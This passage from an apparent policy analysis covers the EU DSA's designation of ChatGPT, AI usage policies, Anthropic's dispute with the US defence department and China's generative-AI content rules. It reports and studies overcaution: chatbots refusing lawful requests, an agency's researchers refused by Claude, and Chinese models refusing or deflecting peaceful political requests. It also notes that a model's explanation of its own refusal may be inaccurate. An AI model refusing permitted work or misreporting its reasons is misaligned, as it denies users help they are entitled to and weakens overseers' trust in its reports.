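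The delay also had a legal cause. The Act's definition of a search engine does not mention chatbots, and ChatGPT composes an answer, whereas a conventional search engine returns links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should consider what the service does for users, not the form of its results. The Commission reached the same outcome by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

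OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections, minors, mental well-being and fundamental rights. It must also undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish an archive of the advertisements it shows.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover, because many conversations involve no web search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the chat function could count as a "related system" of the search engine, in which case OpenAI would have to assess the chat function's risks too. They also argue that OpenAI must examine how the underlying model selects and ranks information even if the chat function does not count. The Grok investigation may help settle the question, because it also concerns the term "related system".

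The designation gives ChatGPT's users no new right of appeal. Article 14 applies to search engines, so OpenAI must publish its restrictions and apply them proportionately. But Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information for users, and Articles 20 and 21 cover online platforms, which also spread that information to the public. Some of ChatGPT's features may meet those definitions. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) points to its custom applications, which users can build and share. If OpenAI removed one of these from its public store, the maker would be in much the same position as the woman in Ghent and would have a good argument for being given reasons and an appeal.

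### Why a refusal is different from a removal

An AI developer can copy much of the DSA's procedure. It can publish its usage policy, tell a customer which rule they broke and let them appeal. This works best for account suspensions, because each has a date, a person it affects and a stated or discoverable reason. A reviewer can examine the conversations and restore the account.

Usually, however, a chatbot enforces its developer's rules by declining a request. If a campaign worker asks for a leaflet about immigration and the model refuses, the company has removed nothing, because the worker's message is still there and the leaflet never existed. Article 17 concerns restrictions on information that the user provided, and a refusal to produce new information does not fit that wording well.

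The refusal may also not be a decision in the ordinary sense. It might follow from a rule in the usage policy, a separate filter, or training that made the model too cautious about a subject, and the company may not know which. The worker could rephrase the request and get the leaflet, but then nobody would have a reason to correct the original mistake.

Even a successful appeal would achieve less against an AI developer than against a social network, which can restore a photograph without changing the rest of its system. An appeal body could declare that the usage policy permits the leaflet, but the developer might have to retrain the model or change its instructions to make it write the leaflet reliably, and that would affect other users too.

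Developers could still give better reasons. A chatbot could show whether a usage rule or a filter caused a refusal and link to the relevant text, and the developer could let users flag refusals they consider wrong. Where possible, the explanation would need to come from the system that applied the rule, because a model's own account of why it refused may be inaccurate. Outside testers could submit the same lawful requests many times and publish how often the model declined them. This would measure the kind of error that users' appeals reveal on social networks, and it would also cover wrongful refusals that users never complain about.

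Risk assessment under Articles 34 and 35 suits this problem better than individual appeals, because it concerns patterns and does not require a user to contest a decision. From January 2027, if ChatGPT's search function regularly refused lawful questions about an election, OpenAI might have to treat this as a risk to civic discourse. The Commission could then require OpenAI to reduce the risk even if no user had complained.

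## AI usage policies in statutes and government contracts

Klyman's survey *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers make their usage policies binding through terms of service or copyright licences. Many developers also build the rules into the model, by filtering training data or training the model not to produce prohibited material. A usage policy can therefore restrict a customer both by contract and through the model's behaviour, and this distinction mattered in Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department.

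Legislators have adopted much less from usage policies than from safety frameworks. Some laws require companies to disclose their policies, and a few prohibit uses that the policies also prohibit. Government customers negotiate over the policies in their contracts.

### What the policies prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, have a changelog of fourteen entries going back to February 2021. In the early years OpenAI reviewed customers' applications before launch and did not allow tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts. In late 2022 it replaced advance review with monitoring. Anthropic's policy, effective from 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, is the most detailed of the three current policies compared here. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter.

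All three companies prohibit child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, the promotion of self-harm, violent extremism, malware, fraud and attempts to get around safety filters. Much of this is already illegal in many countries. The companies differ more over activities that are often lawful.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigns | No campaigning or lobbying | No deception or voter suppression | No misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive |
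| Sexual content involving adults | No sexual violence or non-consensual content; no general ban | No sexually explicit content, including erotic chats | No pornography |
| Weapons | No development, procurement or use | No design, production or operation | No separate rule |
| Police work | Only with OpenAI's approval | No predictive policing, tracking of suspects or decisions in criminal cases | No separate rule, but no tracking of people without consent |
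| Decisions about jobs, housing or insurance | Human review of high-stakes automated actions | Review by a qualified person, and disclosure that AI was involved | Human supervision if the decision could materially harm someone's rights |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for specific partners | Tailored contracts with some government customers | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses, or substantial public benefit |

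Some of these rules are narrower than they look. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that the ban covers campaign messages produced or distributed at scale, and that some other campaign work is allowed. Anthropic lets an insurer pay a claim on Claude's recommendation without human review where the law permits, but a qualified person must review any recommendation to reject a claim. Anthropic's conditions for high-risk uses are no longer limited to output that reaches consumers.

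OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models. OpenAI argues that such training can transfer dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. That may be true, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors, and it appears in the same document as the bans on terrorism and child abuse.

### Laws that require disclosure

Two annexes of the EU's AI Act require the documentation for a general-purpose model to include its acceptable use policy. Annex XI covers the documentation that the provider must have ready for the AI Office and national authorities, and Annex XII covers what it must give companies that build the model into their own products. On the Code of Practice's documentation form, a signatory can link to its policy, attach a copy or state that it has none.

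SB 53 requires a developer's transparency report to include any "generally applicable" restrictions or conditions on the model's use. A special arrangement with one government department is not generally applicable, so the developer can probably leave it out.

Neither law specifies what a company must prohibit. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, but not its usage policy. A developer that ignored its own ban on political campaigning would not violate that requirement. Failing to enforce a ban on malware might violate it, if the developer's framework relied on that enforcement as a safeguard.

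Someone who reads only the current restrictions can also miss a change. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military use in 2024, according to TechRadar. In its only changelog entry for that year, OpenAI said that it had made its policies clearer and more specific to each service, and didn't mention the military. SB 53's duty to explain material changes does not cover usage policies.

### Intimate images and the direction of influence

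Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. AI tools can now make such images from an ordinary photograph. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all banned this before the EU added it to the AI Act's prohibited practices. The prohibition, part of a package of amendments that entered into force in July, applies from 2 December 2026.

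Company policy thus came before AI regulation, but not before public law in general. England and Wales made it a crime in 2015 to share private sexual photographs without consent in order to cause distress. In May 2024 the EU adopted a directive that requires member states to criminalise sharing manipulated sexual images as well. Google's explicit ban followed that December. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* presented the wording as a clarification, not a new policy, so Google had presumably already prohibited such images under broader rules.

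There is little evidence that the EU took the category from the companies' usage policies. It legislated after the scandal over Grok undressing people in images, which suggests that a failure to prevent the harm influenced legislators more than any company's list of banned uses.

Google may grant exceptions to its own policy where it thinks the public benefit outweighs the harm, and any developer can rewrite its terms, but no developer can waive the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act. These prohibitions can bind the companies that supply AI systems as well as the people who use them, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

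For several other categories, the companies clearly adapted their policies to the law. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited uses including social scoring, some facial recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's policy now contains close equivalents of all three. OpenAI updated its policies four days before Article 5 took effect, to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", and its help page for customers lists the uses the article forbids. Anthropic bans biometric systems that infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, the same list in the same order as Article 5. Anthropic (2024) had already cited changing laws as one reason for updating its policy.

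These rules apply to customers everywhere, so an employer in Texas may not use ChatGPT to infer its workers' emotions either. A European statute has in effect become a contract term for American companies, though OpenAI could remove the term for customers outside Europe at any time.

### Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a national security version, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy always prohibited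 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in place, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Any manufacturer might make the first argument, which is about the limits of its product. The second is a judgment about what the law should prohibit, and it is easier to see why officials objected to a supplier making it.

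In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept this term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

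Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump accused it of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even if it had nothing to do with defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

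### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had denied it a fair process before acting. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the first statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. An email sent on 4 March also counted against the government. In it, the official whose memo had justified the designation told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

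In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026). But Lin did not require the department to accept Anthropic's terms. She wrote that it was free to choose another supplier, and objected to the much wider penalties.

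On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held that this statute does not require a bad motive, but did not dispute Lin's reading that the first statute does. The dissenting judge thought the second statute does require one.

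The courts differed more on what Anthropic could do to the department. Lin found that the usage policy was only a contractual limit, and that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The appeals court's majority emphasised that, by its own admission, Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed.

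As evidence, the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also considered. The agency had been using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

Both courts' descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic cannot change a model that the department already has but does train the next one. The department can test each new model before using it, as Lin pointed out, which weakens the case for a ban. Testing may still miss a refusal that occurs only in circumstances that are unusual elsewhere but may be common in war.

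The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. The appeals ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

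### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within a day of Trump's order. It said it had three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is less absolute. It allows use "for all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to permit without its two exceptions.

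The contract prohibits the AI system from independently directing weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department can change its own policy. But OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the directive on testing autonomous weapons but not for the policy that determines when a human must be in control.

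The first published text ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. An amendment announced on 2 March prohibits intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. This is an improvement, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" do not address one of Anthropic's fears, that Claude would collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

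OpenAI relies more on technical control than on the contract's wording. It runs the models in the cloud, operates its own filters, and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. It says this lets it check for itself that nobody crosses the red lines. If so, the department accepted a supplier with more continuing control over its model than Lin found Anthropic to have, even though it excluded Anthropic for fear of how Anthropic might use its control. OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract, and The Intercept (2026) complained that the public has to take the company's word for the protections.

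In July OpenAI published broader principles for national security work. Under them, it will not support decisions on the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability", which is looser than a flat ban on directing autonomous weapons. In November it incorporated the principles into its general usage policy, so terms it first worked out with one customer now shape the rules for others.

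### Who chooses the categories

A disclosure law lets the company decide which uses to prohibit. When a statute prohibits a use, the legislature makes that decision, and the company's own ban becomes at most an additional safeguard. In a government contract, the customer can reject the company's prohibitions, and a customer as powerful as the US military can punish a supplier for insisting on them.

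Usage policies have not been codified in the way safety frameworks have. No American or EU rule requires developers to write a usage policy with particular contents and follow it, although China's government prescribes content categories itself. Legislatures probably needed less help from the companies here. They already had laws on fraud, harassment and privacy, but almost none on how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous.

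Military use is an exception, because the companies' rules address questions that legislators have largely left open. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) argued that the democratic process should settle many of these questions, and supported legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Without such a law, OpenAI and the department can renegotiate the limits in their contract, which the public has never seen in full.

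## China's rules on what generative AI may say

In China the state lists the content that a chatbot must avoid, and companies write the tests and filters to keep it out. SB 53 instead prescribes a procedure and largely lets each developer decide what counts as dangerous. Chinese officials also check most public chatbots before release, a step that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code includes.

### The Interim Measures of 2023

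The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* jointly with six other government bodies, including the police ministry. The measures came into force on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official values, which include patriotism and harmony. It prohibits content that incites subversion of the state, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also covers discrimination, unfair commercial conduct and individuals' rights.

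Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before launch. The requirement covers all typical public chatbots and image generators, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

The first draft, from April 2023, was stricter. It would have required every service to be assessed and training data to be "true and accurate". The compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and some government research institutes objected. The final text limited the assessment to services covered by Article 17 and required only effective measures to improve the data.

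### The 31 risks

A company needs test questions and a pass mark to check a model against a phrase like "harming the nation's image." *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003) from the government's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes how to set both. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China turned it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard took effect in November 2025. Both documents list 31 risks in five groups.

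| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, harm to mental health |
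| Failures in sensitive services such as medicine | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers |

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a single "safety" standard can cover both privacy and criticism of the state. Western law also regulates much of what the last four groups cover. It differs most from the first group, which protects the political system and includes, as its last item, any other content that Chinese law prohibits.

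GB/T 45654-2025 is formally only a recommended standard, and it now labels its list of risks "for reference". But its introduction says it supports filing, and a company that needs the CAC's approval has little reason to ignore it. The EU Code is likewise voluntary but tied to a binding law.

### One filing from start to finish

Suppose a start-up in Chengdu has trained its own text chatbot and wants to offer it to the public. The numbers below come from the 2025 standard.

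Before the start-up copies a news website into its training data, it checks a sample of the site. If more than 5% of the content contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, it must leave the site out. It checks the data again after collecting it, and filters everything it keeps. For the assessment, staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must pass. Software also checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

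The start-up then compiles at least 10,000 keywords for its filters and at least 2,000 test questions. The test set must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130, so the company chooses how to distribute the remaining 870. Staff judge the model's answers to 1,000 randomly selected questions, and software judges its answers to a random selection of the same size. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

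The standard also limits refusals, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss anything political. The start-up writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In a random sample of 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 285 of the first and no more than 15 of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", people officially honoured for dying for the country.

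Under the 2024 document, the start-up could assess itself or hire somebody else to do it. If it assessed itself, three people had to sign the report: its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal assessment.

The start-up files with its provincial CAC office, and a national review follows, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Officials then test the model directly, in several rounds. ChinaTalk found the procedures poorly formalised and constantly changing. The start-up must separately file its algorithm with the central CAC (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026), but ChinaTalk describes that filing as largely a formality.

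Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that approval takes three to six months. Beijing officials claimed in February 2026 that individual guidance had cut the city's average approval time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Once approved, the start-up must display its model's name and filing number. Under the standard, it should update its keywords every week and its test questions every month. It must also suspend users who keep entering prohibited content. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets the company set and announce its own limit. Another firm that builds an app on the approved model through its programming interface needs only a simpler local registration.

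Filing has become routine. The CAC had approved 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* gives a total of 988 at the end of June 2026. These totals count only completed filings, so they don't show how many companies failed or gave up.

Officials' direct tests close a loophole that SB 53 leaves open. The Chengdu start-up writes its own test questions and could choose easy ones, much as a Californian developer can choose a lenient threshold. But the Chinese official can ask harder questions and withhold approval. This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. The Chinese case shows that prior approval strengthens a regulator whatever its aims, including protecting itself from criticism.

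### How Chinese models answer

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They generally asked each model each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

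When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave completely wrong answers more often, about 22% of the time for DeepSeek, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

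The regulation is an obvious possible cause, but Pan and Xu also considered others. Decades of censorship have removed information from the Chinese texts on which models train. If this were the whole explanation, Chinese models should have refused much less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes a general technical weakness a less likely explanation.

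ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, refused least. The regulation may explain the difference, but so may ChatGLM's origin at a university, and one model is not enough to separate the two explanations. Pan and Xu say they have not shown that the regulation caused the refusals.

The models in that study date from 2023 and early 2025. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones with a more precise design. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that each request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Asked in English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about the foreign democracy and 29% of those about the invented place. Kimi, for example, offered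 a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but not for the same petition in Chinese cities.

The requests also varied in whether they supported the government and whether they involved organising other people. The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anybody. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but suppressed posts that could bring people together. None of the 31 risks expressly covers a peaceful rally for the government. The nearest is "undermining national unity and social stability", so if companies were applying the published list, they were reading it broadly.

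The 42% figure also shows a limit of the standard's cap on refusals. The cap covers only questions the company has chosen as ones its model should answer, so a model can meet it and still refuse many lawful requests outside that list. The models were able to distinguish criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, the three models that never refused this task recognised 95% of the pure criticism as involving no mobilisation.

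When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in outright refusal rates between requests about China and those about a foreign country fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20. But more of the answers to political requests avoided helping without refusing, often by directing the user to official channels. Such answers, which a count of refusals would miss, rose from 2% in English to 23% in Chinese.

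American models were not neutral either, refusing 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) likewise found that Claude and GPT refused questions about political figures more often when asked in Chinese. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which Claude Sonnet's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answers 68.8% of the time. When the same researchers trained a model on 64,000 additional examples of state-scripted text, it began to describe China as democratic. Chinese state media can therefore influence a foreign model through its training text, even if the model never went through a filing.

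### Rules for human-like services

China has since extended its rules to cover how a product behaves as well as what a model says. Rules on AI services that interact with users as if they were human took effect on 15 July 2026. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) records that regulators were preparing them in late 2025. As the date approached, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable their customised human-like agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

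### Companies' part in the Chinese rules

Chinese AI companies help draft some of the rules they follow. About 40 organisations drafted GB/T 45654-2025, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, universities and a research institute of the police ministry. Nobody has published who proposed which clause. The companies probably had more influence over sampling methods and pass rates, which affect their costs, than over the ban on subversion, which was already in the Measures.

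Chinese developers have also made voluntary promises about severe risks. In December 2024, seventeen companies pledged through a state-backed industry alliance to assess their models before release. Zhang and colleagues report that a July 2025 revision extended the pledge to the abuse of AI in "frontier fields" and attracted five new signatories. That month, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework for developers. It sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should add protection and oversight, and "red lines", at which a developer may have to stop development or release. These lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds do.

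Chinese developers' practice is less advanced. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but Zhang and colleagues found that none had published the framework it promised. Eight of the twenty signatories, including Western companies, had broken this promise. A separate survey by Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

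The government has treated these dangers more lightly than political content. In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for AI that helps with malware or with biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for these risks. The requirements of the 2025 standard omit the passage. A separate government framework, updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it is not binding. A Chinese developer therefore faces detailed tests on subversion but mostly voluntary guidance on bioweapons. California's law covers bioweapons but not political content.

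### Mandated content and mandated procedure

| | China | California's SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the harms | The state, in 31 categories | The legislature names the catastrophic risks; developers set the thresholds | The Code names four risks; providers identify others and set their own limits |
| Who judges the result | The CAC, before release | The developer, before release; the Attorney General can sue if it breaks its own framework | The provider, before release; the Commission can challenge it later |
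| How outsiders can contest it | Comments on drafts; complaints to the provider | Elections; reports by whistleblowers | Comments on drafts; pressure on the Commission and Parliament |
| How the rules change | Regulators rewrite the standard; companies update keywords weekly and questions monthly | The legislature amends the risks; developers rewrite their frameworks | A new version of the Code; providers revise their frameworks |
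| What the public can see | The standard and the approved services, but not necessarily a company's keywords, questions or results | Published frameworks and risk summaries, with redactions | Summaries, where publication is necessary |

Western law sometimes prohibits specific content too. Companies have no more choice about following the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images than about following China's ban on separatist content. But the EU ban protects the person in the picture, while several of China's bans protect its government.

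China's published standard is more specific than anything in SB 53. It sets a 90% pass rate and a minimum number of questions, but it does not list the keywords a company blocks or the questions it considers extreme. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who made a request sees the model refuse it. Researchers have to reconstruct the rules from the models' answers.

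China can also change its rules quickly. The Measures took effect about four months after the first draft was released. TC260 released draft technical requirements for feedback in October 2023 and published the final version four months later. When the document became a national standard in 2025, regulators revised the details but kept the 31 risks and the main pass rates. They chose to keep them, since they faced no procedural obstacle to changing them comparable to a divided Congress.

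A rule is not legitimate just because regulators can revise it quickly. The regulators accept comments on drafts, and companies seem to have won real concessions in 2023, but Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government that decides what harms the nation's image. The rules also restrict a tool that people might use to object to them. Judging by Liu and colleagues' experiment, a Chinese chatbot would probably not help a citizen with a petition against the standard.

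A Californian developer can rewrite its safety framework faster than Chinese regulators can replace a national standard, and neither needs the public's consent. But Californians can freely criticise the new version and elect legislators who will impose a stricter one.

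## Whether publication makes company-written rules legitimate

Californians can read and criticise a developer's safety framework, but they cannot vote on it. Supporters of laws like SB 53 rely heavily on this openness. Openness answers one serious complaint about private power, that the people it affects cannot find out how it works. It is harder to show that openness also gives a company the right to set the rules.

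### The argument from publicity

Philosophers use "publicity" for the requirement that rules be open to the people who live under them. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, made publicity part of his definition of an institution. In his account, everyone taking part knows what the rules demand of them and of others, and knows that the others know this too, just as they would if the rules had resulted from an agreement.

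Rawls was writing about the basic structure of a whole society, so applying his argument to a company's safety document stretches it. But the exception he made for groups within an institution fits the case well. Such a group could keep its rules to itself if they served generally accepted ends and "others are not adversely affected". A company could therefore keep its rules on office hours private, but not its decision on how much help with a biological weapon is too much, because an attack with the weapon would kill outsiders.

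In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) applies the idea to AI. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. To govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. Anyone who governs when the stakes are high must be able to justify what they use their power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it. Lazar's publicity requirement is that a reasonably competent member of the community can tell whether those with power have the right to it and are using it properly. He bases this partly on equality, arguing that people who cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals.

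A usage policy easily fits this definition of governing, and Lazar's examples of decisions that may need explaining include which prompts ChatGPT refuses. A safety framework is a less obvious case, because its instructions are for the developer's own staff and the public's only part is to bear the risk. But the choice of a threshold affects the prospects of people outside the company, and under SB 53 the state enforces the text that the company chose, so the developer is at least close to governing.

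### Three claims about publication

Somebody who defends publication may be making any of three claims:

1. Publication lets outsiders criticise the rules.
2. Publication makes the company behave better.
3. Publication gives the company the right to decide.

Criticism requires a text specific enough to check, people with the time and skill to check it, and the freedom to publish what they find. The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI show that these conditions are sometimes met.

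For criticism to improve a company's behaviour, critics must be able to harm the company, for example by driving away customers or staff or by suing it, or its managers must care about embarrassment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses what the political theorist Jon Elster called the civilizing force of hypocrisy. People who argue in public have to give reasons that others could share, even if their real motive is selfish. A developer can hardly announce that it chose a lenient threshold because a strict one would delay a product. Once it has given a more respectable reason, critics can hold it to that reason, though a company that expects this may write less.

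The argument that publication gives a company the right to decide would run as follows:

1. Nobody may govern people by rules that those people cannot know.
2. The developer has published its rules, so people can know them.
3. Therefore, the developer has the right to govern by these rules.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises. The first premise implies that secret rules are illegitimate, but not that every public rule is legitimate. The argument is valid only with a further premise, that publishing a rule is enough to earn the right to make it.

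One of Lazar's examples helps show why that premise is false. A town appoints 100 special constables to issue penalties for littering, but it selects them secretly and keeps no record. None of them can prove their authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any. The reverse case would be 100 residents who publish their names, a clear list of littering offences and a scale of penalties, and apply the list consistently, although nobody has appointed them. They would have no authority to fine anyone, even though their rules were completely public.

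Kant's test has the same limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, passing it does not show that a principle is right, and the powerful pass it more easily. A ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will execute rebels, because the announcement does not endanger his plan. A developer can likewise announce that it may relax its safeguards if a rival does, partly because most readers have no way to stop it. Rawls's definition has a similar gap, since people can know everything they would know if they had agreed to the rules without having agreed to them.

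### Expertise and elections as sources of authority

Developers could also claim the right to decide because they know their models better than anybody else. Some philosophers hold that competence is enough to justify power. Lazar rejects that view, arguing that the political community must also authorise power. Even if competence were enough, developers would need two kinds, and their technical expertise gives them only one. OpenAI's staff may be the best judges of whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but they have no special knowledge of how large a risk of an epidemic the public should accept in return for a better chatbot.

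The better defence is that California's elected legislature passed SB 53 knowing that developers would write their own thresholds. On this view, the companies' authority comes from the statute, and publication only lets voters see how the companies use it. This argument has some force, because legislatures often delegate details and voters who dislike the arrangement can elect people who will change it.

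But the statute gives much less democratic backing to any particular threshold in a framework than to the duty to write one. The legislature approved only the duty. It could not know the thresholds in advance, and a company may later rewrite them. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, and consent is doubtful if the person giving it does not know what they are consenting to. Legislatures also usually delegate to officials whom the government can instruct or dismiss and who do not profit from lenient rules. And most of the people a catastrophe could kill do not vote in California.

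### When disclosure changes behaviour

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared laws that make organisations publish information to reduce a specific risk or improve a service. They found that such laws work when people can easily use the information in choices they already make, and the organisation notices those choices and responds. Los Angeles restaurants, for example, have to display a letter grade for hygiene at the entrance. Diners understand the grade at once and can eat elsewhere, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen.

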